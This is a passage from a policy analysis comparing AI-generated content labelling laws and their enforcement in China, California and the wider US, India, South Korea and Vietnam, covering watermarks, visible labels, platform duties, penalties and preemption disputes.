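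A parallel campaign focused on labels for short videos. During a trial in March, six platforms updated the labels on about 600,000 videos, according to Yang's *China's internet regulator announces new video standards* (2026). In the two months or so after the May order, platforms removed 241,000 videos, penalised 21,000 accounts and corrected or added labels 1.275 million times. The state-run news site 中国网 reported these CAC figures in *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (2026).

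The police pursue AI-made rumours separately, and published ten cases on 24 November, as 梁 and 郝 (2026) report in *公安部网安局公布10起使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言案例*. Labelling duties have continued to grow. Since 1 September 2026, AI-made micro-dramas (series of very short episodes) have had to carry a notice in every episode, according to *中國9月起施行新規* (2026) by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社.

### What the totals measure

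The campaign totals are poor evidence about labelling. The CAC described seven kinds of case in its second-phase results, and none was simply a missing label. They included altered classics, fake disaster scenes, face-swapped celebrities, violent videos and chatbots with sexual content. Many of these items would have broken Chinese rules even if correctly labelled.

The 1.275 million label corrections are more relevant because they count labels. But they cover all the categories in the short-video system, and the accounts that the CAC named in July had posted staged scenes, such as a delivery rider's invented hardships. Nobody outside the platforms can tell how many of the corrections concerned AI.

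Calculating a compliance rate also requires knowing how much AI content people post. Yu's article gives the most useful official figures. In the first four months, large Chinese generators labelled more than 150 billion items and provided users with over a billion labelled files, while platforms added notices to more than 220 million items. The platforms' total equals about 0.15% of the items the generators labelled and 22% of the files they provided. Neither percentage is a compliance rate, because most of the 150 billion items may be chatbot answers that nobody posted, many of the files may have stayed on people's phones, and some of the posts with notices came from other generators.

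OCPL compares the 960,000 items removed in two months of the 2025 campaign with the more than 130 million videos uploaded in China every day. This gives a sense of scale, but most of those videos were presumably lawful and many had nothing to do with AI.

Independent measurements are scarce. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling under EU law, notes that there is little systematic evidence of how social media platforms label AI content. The best evidence for China is informal. In early June 2026, OCPL's author still found many obviously AI-generated videos without labels on WeChat and Xiaohongshu. A ChinaTalk researcher had found the same on Xiaohongshu in February. Neither observation includes a sample size, and both cover only videos that looked artificial, so they show that some AI content is unlabelled but not how much.

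According to Yu, in a survey one month after the rules took effect, 76.4% of internet users said they had clearly noticed more labels, and 60% said the labels helped them identify AI content. The secretariat of the committee responsible for cybersecurity standards ran the survey, so it was assessing a system it had helped to build. Still, a visible increase in labels is plausible because many platforms changed their upload forms.

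The big Chinese generators probably do mark most of their domestic output, because the CAC can inspect them before launch and publicly name and punish them, and a label costs them little. But the share of AI posts on Chinese platforms that carry a notice is unknown, and it could be well below the 80% that the effective norm requires.

### Traceability and the control of speech

The CAC defends labelling on grounds of traceability and trust. Yu wants people to be able to tell from a file what was generated by AI, who generated it and where it came from. He argues that the abuse of AI has eroded public trust in online information. He says labels also help to identify forged evidence in court, clarify who owns a work and stop people from abusing online shops' refund policies. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing quoted by Geopolitechs, says the aim is to limit false and harmful information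 without spoiling the user's experience, and to make content easier to trace.

One objection to the labelling rules is that a system for tracing false content can also trace people whose speech the state dislikes. The metadata contains the provider's name or code and a reference number. According to OCPL, providers must keep logs of what their systems generate and share labelling information with the authorities. An investigator who has a file with its metadata intact could use it to identify the provider, then use the provider's logs to find the user's account.

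Official descriptions of enforcement give this objection some support. Yu himself lists threats to "social stability and national security" among the reasons for labelling. In June 2026 the CAC penalised accounts for AI-made falsehoods about the armed forces that had "damaged the military's image" (Jiang, 2026, *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information*). In January the broadcasting regulator had begun a campaign against AI-altered videos of classic dramas, historical subjects and revolutionary figures, and seven platforms removed about 4,871 of them within a week, according to Xiong. The regulator objected to how these videos portrayed their subjects, whereas a label would only have told viewers that the videos were artificial.

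The Chinese state could already find and punish people before it required labels. On 10 March 2025 a man named Xu used an AI app to invent a story about a celebrity's gambling losses. By 14 March the police had identified him and published their findings, and he received eight days' detention. The labelling rules took effect six months later. They also do little to help the state find a careful dissident, who can remove the metadata by taking a screenshot. The rules are probably more useful as a reason to remove posts, because a platform that takes down a video for lacking a label does not have to show that anything in it is false.

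That power can harm people who haven't used AI. OCPL reports that writers on Xiaohongshu and Weibo complain of false accusations, and that digital artists have begun to livestream their drawing to prove they do it themselves.

A user whom the media call Tang sued a platform in the Beijing Internet Court after it classified a short answer he had posted as unlabelled AI text, hid it and barred him from posting for a day. The platform said that both software and human reviewers had checked the text, and that its methods were a trade secret. According to a November 2026 CCTV News report, the court decided that Tang could not reasonably be expected to have drafts of something he had written on the spot. It held that the platform, which controlled the algorithm, had to justify the result in terms a user could understand. Because the platform had not done so, the court ordered it to restore the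 answer and delete the violation from Tang's record.

The ruling gives users some protection, but it also makes the "suspected" category riskier for platforms to act on. A platform may have to answer to the CAC if it misses AI content, and may have to explain its detector to a judge if it penalises someone for human-written work. China National Radio reported that the same court accepted 6,909 cases about platforms' penalties in the first ten months of 2026, up from 311 in all of 2024. Most of the examples it described concerned online selling and livestreams rather than AI.

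## The United States: California's law and the fight over federal preemption

The United States has no national labelling mandate, so it does not count towards the legal norm. The nearest substitute is the California AI Transparency Act, which covers the big American generators because Californians can use them. The legislature passed the Act in 2024 as SB 942, extended it to platforms and camera makers in 2025 through AB 853, and rewrote much of it in 2026 through SB 1000. The Act took effect on 2 August 2026, and the SB 1000 version replaced it 59 days later.

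### What California requires now

The original Act covered only providers with more than a million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000 removed that threshold on 30 September 2026, as the bill's text, published by CalMatters (2026), shows. Anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California is now a provider, however small. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, sets out the other main changes:

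| Subject | From 2 August 2026 | Since 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers covered | Those with more than a million monthly users | All whose systems are open to the public in California |
| Visible label | Provider must offer users the option | No duty |
| Machine-readable mark | Compulsory | Compulsory, and must also show whether AI created or only altered the content |
| Free checking tool | Provider's own detector | Provider's own tool or a qualifying one from another company |
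| Exempt media | Games, television, streaming, films and interactive experiences not made by users | Only video games not made by users |

The Act's main requirement is now a compulsory mark, which it calls a latent disclosure. The mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" and work with widely recognised industry standards, as far as technically feasible. The requirement applies to images, video and audio. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* points out that a company whose system writes text also counts as a provider, but such a company does not have to mark the text.

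California's exemption for light editing is easier to apply than the EU's. SB 1000 lists the edits that need no mark, such as cropping, resizing, sharpening and colour changes, so a program can check whether an edit is exempt. The European Commission often asks instead whether an edit changes the meaning. California's list also exempts crops that completely change a photograph's meaning, for example by cutting out the person who threw the first punch.

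The free detector is now called a "disclosure verification tool". It must accept an uploaded file or a link, report any data it finds about the system that made the content, and be usable from other companies' software. It may not reveal personal information unless the person concerned has expressly agreed. The new name is more accurate because these tools look only for a provider's own mark. Indicator's tests in August showed that even finding that mark is hard.

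California's rule on visible labels was always weak. Under the old text, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, a provider had to offer users a clear and conspicuous label, but users could decline it, as anyone who meant to deceive would. SB 1000 removed the requirement to offer one. According to its findings, visible and hidden information can conflict and so damage trust. California therefore requires no visible label from the provider, and the Act has never required one from the deployer. A Californian newspaper can publish an AI picture of a flooded market square without a label and not breach the Act.

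Viewers will depend on the platforms for any label they see. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) requires large platforms, from 1 January 2027, to detect standard provenance data in the files they distribute and show users what it reveals. They also may not knowingly strip out such data where it is technically feasible to keep it. The duty covers social networks, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. If the flood picture still has its metadata when it reaches Instagram, Instagram will have to show the stranger who sees it there what the metadata reveals. A screenshot of the picture, however, may carry no data that Instagram is required to detect.

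Requirements for websites that host AI models take effect on the same date, and those for makers of new cameras and phones follow on 1 January 2028. People keep cameras for years, so for a long time after that, a missing mark will be little help in judging whether a photograph is real.

### Penalties and enforcement

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for providers, platforms and device makers. The state attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue, and can recover legal costs if they win. The Act gives ordinary viewers no right to sue.

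If a court counted one violation a day, a company that ignored the marking duty for a whole year would owe about $1.8 million. That would hurt a start-up but hardly affect Google. The sum could be far larger if courts counted every unmarked picture as a separate violation, which the law's wording does not clearly rule out. The maximum EU fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, is a much more serious threat to a large company.

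Providers also have duties towards businesses that license their systems. The August version required a provider to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee had disabled the mark, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The provider now has 72 hours to either end the licence or send a warning. A warned licensee has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it. If it does neither, the provider must report it to the attorney general. But the provider has no duty to look for violations, so the rule will mostly catch licensees that someone else has exposed.

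As of 6 December 2026, there appears to be no public record of Attorney General Rob Bonta suing or settling with anyone under the Act. His office has acted on other AI matters. On 29 September it subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of what it calls the Hugging Face incident (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In November Bonta joined a coalition of 42 attorneys general opposing a sale of chat histories from more than 21 million accounts (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026).

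Four months without public enforcement is weak evidence about how California will enforce the Act. SB 1000 changed the duties midway through that period and barred earlier lawsuits over conduct that the new text allows, so a cautious prosecutor had good reason to wait. A lack of enforcement through 2027 would be stronger evidence, because the platform duties will apply by then and anyone with an Instagram account will be able to check whether labels appear.

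The Act has solid political support in California. SB 1000 took effect immediately because the legislature passed it as an urgency statute, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house. An analysis for a state Senate committee, published by the California Legislature, recorded no timely opposition. The governor also signed a ban on deleting digital watermarks, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Congress or the courts are much more likely to weaken California's law than the state itself is.

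### Narrower laws in other states

Most state action concerns particular uses of AI, such as New York's rule on invented performers in advertising. California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 1050, in its 2026 session. Unlike New York's law, it covers audio-only advertisements (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). A company that advertises nationally would then have to follow two definitions of much the same thing.

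Election deepfakes are the most common subject of state laws on AI content. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counted 28 states with such laws in 2025. Texas and Minnesota ban some deceptive deepfakes shortly before an election, while most of the others, including Washington State, allow them with a disclosure. These laws apply only to political messages about candidates, usually for a limited period, so they don't cover other fakes, such as an AI-generated video of a flood.

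Federal law on AI content deals mainly with removal. Since May 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, has enforced a requirement that platforms remove intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a request. The penalty is up to $53,088 per violation, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag*.

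### Could Washington override California?

Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The Trump administration has sought it for AI since 2025. The pro-business legal group WLF (2026) quotes the president's demand for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order on AI preemption, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

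The executive order can't repeal state laws, but it directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also asked the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, including any that might force AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. California's Act is a possible target because it compels disclosure, but the administration would still have to persuade a judge that the disclosure requirement is unconstitutional or that an existing federal law overrides the Act.

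In March 2026 the White House proposed a framework under which Congress would pass a statute preempting state laws that "impose undue burdens" on AI development, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology vendor.

On 4 June, two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released the first serious bipartisan text, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use or deploy them. But Trahan's office said the draft would preempt part of SB 942 on watermarking, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

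That reading is open to challenge. The draft defined development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, such as training it and deciding whether it is safe to release. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that courts would probably look at a state law's practical effect and strike down a law that companies could obey only by changing how they develop models, even if it was written to regulate deployment. Under that test, much of California's marking duty should survive, because a company can add metadata to a picture, or a watermark to its pixels, after the model has generated it. The case for preemption is stronger for a watermark that the developer builds into the model during training. Platform and camera duties look safe, since neither regulates model development.

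The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas tied to catastrophic risk: disclosure of how companies manage that risk, outside audits, and the reporting of safety incidents. The bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of events such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

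A labelling law falls outside all three areas. The FRONTIER Act covers disclosures about a model's characteristics only if they relate to catastrophic risk, and the version number in a picture's metadata does not. The June draft may have threatened part of California's Act, but its successor appears to leave all of it in place. Nobody seems to have fought for watermarking in particular; it benefited because the sponsors needed to narrow what the bill would preempt.

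The FRONTIER Act was still before House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless the outgoing Congress passes it. The November midterms then changed the negotiations. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold both chambers from January. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but sees a chance of a federal standard. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, observes that the new Congress wants to regulate but still faces the president's veto.

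A broad federal bar on state AI laws with nothing in return is now very unlikely before 2029. Democrats could still accept some preemption in exchange for federal rules they want. Such a deal could include a federal labelling requirement or override state labelling laws.

### The First Amendment

Even if Congress does nothing, courts could also strike down a labelling law. The First Amendment restricts laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them. When a law dictates the content of speech, courts usually apply strict scrutiny. Few laws pass this test, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and to use the least restrictive means.

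Courts often apply a more lenient test to laws that require businesses to disclose facts. The test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to mention that losing clients might still owe costs. Under this test, the government may require purely factual and uncontroversial information in advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states, extended the test to aims other than preventing deception. It let Berkeley require phone shops to give customers a notice about radio-frequency exposure.

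Courts have rejected disclosure rules even under the easier test, partly because the rules took up too much of the speaker's space. In 2018 the Supreme Court rejected a California rule requiring unlicensed pregnancy centres to add a 29-word notice to their advertisements in as many as 13 languages. A year later the Ninth Circuit blocked a San Francisco rule requiring soft-drink advertisements to give 20% of their space to a health warning.

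The hidden mark looks fairly safe by these standards. It records which company's system made a file and when, which is hardly controversial, and it takes up no space in the picture. The best argument against it is that an AI picture is usually not an advertisement. It may be a user's political cartoon, in which case a court might refuse to apply the easier test. The Ninth Circuit refused to apply it in 2024, when X challenged a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate content. But that law, unlike the hidden mark, made companies explain their policies on contested categories such as hate speech.

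Visible labels are at greater risk. One of California's election laws, AB 2839, restricted deceptive AI content about candidates and protected satire only if it carried a label. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement with an AI imitation of her voice, sued. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of the law. The required label was so large that it would have filled the screen of Kohls's video. The judge let stand a rule on spoken disclosures in audio-only content. In August 2025 he ruled that the law violated the First Amendment.

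He also struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to block or label certain election deepfakes. He relied on Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Section 230 may threaten the platform duty that begins in January more than the First Amendment does. California can reasonably answer that the new duty only requires platforms to pass on data already in the file, whereas AB 2655 required them to decide what was deceptive. Still, a platform challenging the duty could cite the recent ruling.

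The rulings suggest that American courts are more likely to accept a label the less viewers notice it. A hidden mark is the easiest to defend, a small factual notice beside a post is harder, and a compulsory caption across a satirical video is almost impossible. SB 1000 dropped the visible label, which made California's law easier to defend in court but less useful to people scrolling through a feed. A federal law would face the same First Amendment limits. The United States is therefore more likely to help bring about the practical norm than the effective one.

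### Should states lead?

Opponents of state leadership object that a company can't easily build a separate generator for each state, so the strictest large state in effect regulates everyone. AFTF, an advocacy group that wants a uniform national framework, told the federal government in a filing that SB 942 is an example of a law that could become a de facto national standard, raise costs and slow innovation. The better version of this complaint is that people in Ohio never voted for California's legislators. Scott Peters, a Democrat who represents a California district, makes the practical case for uniform rules in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), although he is discussing safety standards, not labels.

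Supporters of the states reply that Congress rarely acts. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor on AI legislation into a federal ceiling. He called preemption a "generational mistake". In July, his group's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) welcomed the narrower bill but asked for more changes. Bullock, who wants federal rules for the most advanced models, worries that broad preemption would also block future state laws on risks nobody has seen yet.

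On labelling, the states currently have the stronger argument. The main problem with separate state laws is that they can conflict, and so far there is little conflict over machine-readable marks. California requires marks that work with industry standards, which providers need for Europe anyway. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), three experts who chaired the EU working group on marking described the European rules as "aligned with" California's. The states' argument would weaken if several of them demanded different marks, or visible labels with different wording. Opponents also need to show more than that a state law affects companies elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although out-of-state farmers bore most of the cost.

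### Three paths

A federal labelling duty would need a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. The most likely starting point is S. 1396, a bill by the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell that calls for provenance standards and detection tools. Bloomberg Law reports that it would let the FTC, states and content owners act against people who tamper with provenance information. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that handles the subject and would normally become its chair in January, but she would have to reintroduce the bill.

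Even if the bill passed, it might not count towards the legal norm. The 2024 version required makers of AI tools to let users attach provenance information, which is much weaker than requiring the makers to attach it. Congress would have to strengthen that provision. The president has also shown little interest in new legal requirements. In late September the heads of leading AI companies met him in Washington to endorse self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

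Donald Trump's term runs until 20 January 2029, just after the first judging date of 31 December 2028. A new president and Congress will then have almost two years before the second judging date. A federal labelling duty is therefore unlikely by the first date and considerably more plausible by the second.

The second path, a patchwork led by California, is the most likely one through the end of 2028. It has the fewest conditions, since Congress only has to remain divided and the courts only have to leave the marking duty in place. For the patchwork to change what people see, California must also enforce the platform duty, and companies must apply the rules outside the state. Providers will probably keep marks on output outside California, since they gain little from removing metadata for users in Nevada. Platforms can more easily vary what they display by location, so a user in California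 could see a notice on a marked picture while a user in Nevada sees the same picture without one.

Congress or the courts could roll back California's law. Congress would have to pass something closer to the June draft than to the FRONTIER Act, and would need the consent of the Democrats, who will control what reaches the floor from January. The courts are more plausible, since a challenge needs only one company with standing and a sympathetic judge. But a ruling would probably remove one duty at a time, starting with the platform duty. Providers would still have to mark their files, but platforms could choose whether to tell users about the marks.

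## Labelling laws in the rest of the world

South Korea, India and Vietnam all brought general labelling duties into force within a six-week period at the start of 2026. South Korea and India are G20 members, so their laws are relevant to the legal norm. Most other governments outside the EU and China still rely on voluntary guidance, and Canada and Australia have each dropped a binding proposal.

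### India

India added labelling requirements to its existing rules for internet intermediaries, the companies that store or transmit content for others, rather than passing an AI law. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) could amend these rules without first winning a vote in parliament, and it did so quickly. It published a draft in October 2025 and the final text on 10 February 2026, and the amended rules took effect ten days later.

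India's rules, published in The Gazette of India (2026), apply to "synthetically generated information". The term covers images, recordings and videos that software has made or altered so that they look or sound authentic, and that show a person or event people are likely to take for real. It excludes AI-written text and obvious cartoons. The rules also exempt good-faith editing that doesn't change the material's meaning, along with ordinary documents, training materials and translations. The ministry's examples include removing background noise from a recording and transcribing an interview, according to India TV's *Good-faith AI use exempt as India tightens synthetic content rules* (2026).

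A service that lets people create such content must add a prominent visible label to each item, or a spoken notice at the start of a recording. It must also, as far as technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier so that the file can be traced to the system that made it. The service may not let users remove any of these. The unlabelled downloads that ByteDance sells to Chinese users of Dreamina would therefore break the Indian rule.

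Before publishing a post, social networks with more than five million users must also ask the uploader whether it is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label the post if either the answer or the check indicates AI. India's rules require platforms to verify the uploader's declaration, whereas China's let them rely on it when the metadata is missing. An explanatory note limits verification to "reasonable and proportionate" measures, so a platform that misses a well-made fake has not necessarily broken the rule.

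India bans some realistic AI content even if it is labelled. Services must prevent users from making anything that falsely presents an event as having occurred, in a manner likely to deceive. Suppose the newspaper with the flooded market square were Indian. Its picture would need a label if it illustrated an article on flood risk, but someone who posted the same picture as breaking news might be spreading unlawful content. The company that runs the generator has to decide whether to produce the picture before it can know how the picture will be used.

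#### How big a label?

The October draft required the label to cover at least 10% of the visual display or, in a recording, to be audible during the first 10% of its duration, according to the text reproduced by Courtbook (2025). On a phone screen 15 cm tall, a full-width label would be 1.5 cm high. A fixed size is easy to check, but it disfigures harmless pictures as much as dangerous ones. The final rules dropped the fixed size and require only that the label be prominent, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*.

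On 21 April 2026 the ministry proposed to tighten the rule again. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports that the label would have to stay in clear view for as long as the content plays, so a notice only in the opening seconds of a video would no longer be enough. The ministry gave the public until 7 May to comment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology extended consultation* (2026).

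The continuous label doesn't appear to have become law since. It was part of a wider package of amendments, and in August an official said the ministry might adopt another part separately. That part would require intermediaries to follow the ministry's advisories, guidelines and codes of practice or risk legal action, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). This requirement could matter more than the label proposal, because it might let the ministry change labelling practice with an advisory instead of an amendment.

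#### Penalties and enforcement

The rules set no fine for a missing label. An intermediary that breaks them loses its exemption, under section 79 of the Information Technology Act, from liability for what its users post. This is a serious threat when the content is itself unlawful, such as a defamatory deepfake, because the victim could then pursue the platform as well as the uploader. The platform loses little when the content is harmless, since nobody has a claim against it over, for example, an unlabelled AI picture of a wedding.

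Generators are a harder case. The rules are plainly meant to cover them, but they bind only intermediaries, and a company whose model creates a picture is not obviously storing or transmitting it for somebody else. The news agency ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026) reports that when a member of parliament asked about this in July 2026, the minister, Jitin Prasada, replied that whether an AI service is an intermediary depends on what it does. If a court decided that a particular generator was not an intermediary, the labelling duty would not apply to it, and it would have no exemption to lose. Platforms would still have to check and label uploads.

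Officials said the government would give platforms time to integrate labelling technology before strictly enforcing the rules, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Grants Social Media Platforms Time to Integrate AI-Labelling Tech* (2026), which cites The Economic Times. The companies must be ready to demonstrate that their tools work, but the article gives no date for the end of this period. In November the government sent streaming services and online news publishers an advisory, a much milder step than a penalty, asking for greater care in nine areas, including AI-generated content (Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026)). It had given satellite television channels similar directions less than two weeks earlier.

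### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, a broad statute that both promotes and regulates the AI industry, took effect on 22 January 2026. Its labelling duties apply only to "AI businesses", and the government wrote them to be easy to meet. The science ministry describes its approach as the minimum necessary regulation, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI framework act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*.

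An AI business is a company that develops AI, such as OpenAI or the Korean search company Naver, or one that builds a service on somebody else's model. It must tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI, and it must label what the product generates. For ordinary output, the label can be recognisable to people or readable only by machines. The ministry indicated that an invisible watermark would be enough, according to Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act*. A company that uses a machine-readable label must still tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content, as the law firm Shin & Kim explains in *The AI Basic Act and the Content Industry* (2026).

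The rules are stricter for output that is hard to tell from reality, which must carry a label people can recognise. The ministry's guidelines also distinguish between content that stays inside a service and content that leaves it. A chatbot can show a notice on the screen around its answers, while a file the user exports needs clear marking, according to Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?*. This distinction is sensible because someone who sees an exported picture on Instagram won't see a notice on the generator's own page.

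People and companies that only use AI output in their own work have no labelling duty. The Korean edition of Shin & Kim's newsletter classes them as users. A Korean newspaper could therefore publish the flood picture without adding a label, provided the generator had labelled it. The Act would not require the newspaper to restore a label it had cropped out. In December 2025 the government announced plans to close part of this gap by requiring people who post AI-made advertisements to label them and making platforms responsible for checking.

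Start-ups have objected less to the Act's aim than to its practicality. 정주연 (2026), a legal scholar at the start-up organisation Startup Alliance, writes in a personal capacity that industry broadly accepts the purpose of labelling but questions whether labels will last as content circulates and who is responsible when several companies are involved. She also asks what counts as AI output when AI only edits or assists. She worries that companies will comply formally while the law does little to prevent harm. The Act gives this worry some support, since the duty to label does not extend beyond the business that generated the file.

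#### A duty without fines

South Korea's maximum fine for failing to label AI output is 30 million won, or about $20,400, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*. A company that ignored California's marking duty would owe that much in fines after a little over four days. South Korea isn't collecting fines yet. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the grace period as one year, and Ynetnews gives it as at least one year, so the earliest fines could come in late January 2027.

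Fines may come later. Before the Act took effect, *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described the grace period as lasting several years. It quoted official documents that refer to an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The government had rejected an actual moratorium in September 2025, according to *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions* (Yoo, 2025). It kept the duties but suspended the fines. That month's draft decree raised the idea of a grace period to limit confusion and the burden on companies, according to the Stimson Center think-tank paper *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

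Even without fines, the duty has some effect, mostly on firms that have to plan ahead. The Act applies to foreign companies that serve Koreans and requires some of them to appoint a local representative. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, from the US International Trade Administration, advises exporters to assess compliance before they launch a product there, especially one that uses generative AI. Large providers that already mark their output for Europe need to do little more to comply. The risk to the maker of a small Korean app is low until the grace period ends.

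### Vietnam

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence has one of the world's broadest labelling duties. The National Assembly enacted it on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. It replaced AI provisions in another statute that had been in force for only two months, according to IAPP's *Vietnam's first standalone AI law*. Its design draws heavily on the EU's law. It covers foreign organisations and individuals involved in AI activities in Vietnam, according to LuatVietnam's English translation, *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025).

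Article 11 of Vietnam's AI law requires a machine-readable mark on all AI-generated audio, images and video, according to Vietcetera's *Vietnam Is The First South East Asian Country To Pass An AI*. It also requires systems that deal directly with people to disclose that they are automated (CADE's *Vietnam’s Law on Artificial Intelligence enters into force*). Government Decree 142 added the details of the visible label from 1 May. The label is compulsory when AI-made or AI-edited content might mislead people about whether a person or event is real, or about where the content came from. Vietnam Law Magazine's *Mandatory labels required for AI-generated content* (2026) lists imitations of a real person's face or voice among these cases.

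The decree addresses how a publisher learns that AI was used to make a picture, which the other laws mostly do not. Whoever generates or edits the content must supply the information needed for a label, and whoever publishes it must make sure the label appears, according to Digital Watch's *Vietnam introduces mandatory labels for AI-generated content*. If a Vietnamese design agency made the flood picture for a newspaper, the agency would have to tell the newspaper that AI was involved, and the newspaper would have to tell its readers. Films and artworks can put the disclosure in the opening section, the credits or accompanying material.

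Vietnamese news organisations have had a stricter rule since 1 July 2026 under a separate decree on the press. They must label any text, image, audio or video that AI made or altered if it could mislead the audience about events or people (Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam requires media to label potentially misleading AI-generated content from July* (2026)). The EU, by contrast, lets a newspaper leave AI text unlabelled if an editor has checked it and somebody takes responsibility for it.

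Vietnam's rules are fairly clear about what companies must label, but less clear about what happens if they don't. The AI law doesn't set out detailed penalties. Before the law took effect, TechNode Global, a technology news site, reported that a provider that failed to tell users they were dealing with AI might face administrative fines or criminal proceedings. The science ministry still had technical guidance to publish when the decree came out.

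### Where the designs differ

The six main regimes, with California standing in for the United States, compare as follows:

| Law | Machine-readable mark | Visible label | Platform's duty | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Nearly all output, including text | Deepfakes and some public-interest text | None in the AI Act | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| China | Every generated file | Content that could mislead | Check the file and add a notice | Penalties under other laws, and removal of content |
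| India | Realistic images, audio and video | The same content | Ask the user, verify and label | Loss of exemption from liability |
| South Korea | Allowed instead of a visible label on ordinary output | Output hard to tell from reality | None in the AI Basic Act | Up to 30 million won, suspended |
| Vietnam | All audio, images and video | Content that may pass for real people or events | Depends on who counts as the publisher | No detailed scale in the AI law |
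| California | Images, video and audio | None | Show provenance data, from January 2027 | $5,000 per violation per day |

Hidden marks are the common element. Five of the six jurisdictions require them for at least realistic pictures, and South Korea accepts them for ordinary output. A provider that marks every file could meet most of the requirements in this column with one system, if each regulator accepts the same technique.

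Visible labels are much less uniform, and the biggest difference is in who has to add them. In the EU, the newspaper that publishes the flood picture must label it. In South Korea, the company whose system generated it must. India puts the duty on both that company and the social network, and China adds the user as well. In Vietnam the publisher is responsible, using information from whoever made the picture. If a social network counts as "publishing" what its users post, platforms in Vietnam have as wide a duty as in India. Otherwise, a private copy of the picture may lose its label as easily as in Europe.

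Whether a law covers all AI content or only realistic content also affects the engineering. A generator can mark everything by running the same few lines of code on every file, but to label only realistic scenes of people and events it has to assess each picture, and it will get some wrong. Most providers will probably find it cheaper to put a hidden mark on everything and assess realism only for visible labels, because customers object to needless ones. India is the exception because its rule requires both the visible label and the hidden mark only on realistic content, so a provider there could lawfully leave an AI-drawn dragon with neither.

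These differences matter for the forecast because all such laws count equally towards the legal norm. South Korea, where the $20,400 fine is suspended, adds one country to the total, and so does Germany, where companies risk losing 3% of their worldwide turnover.

### Governments that have not decided

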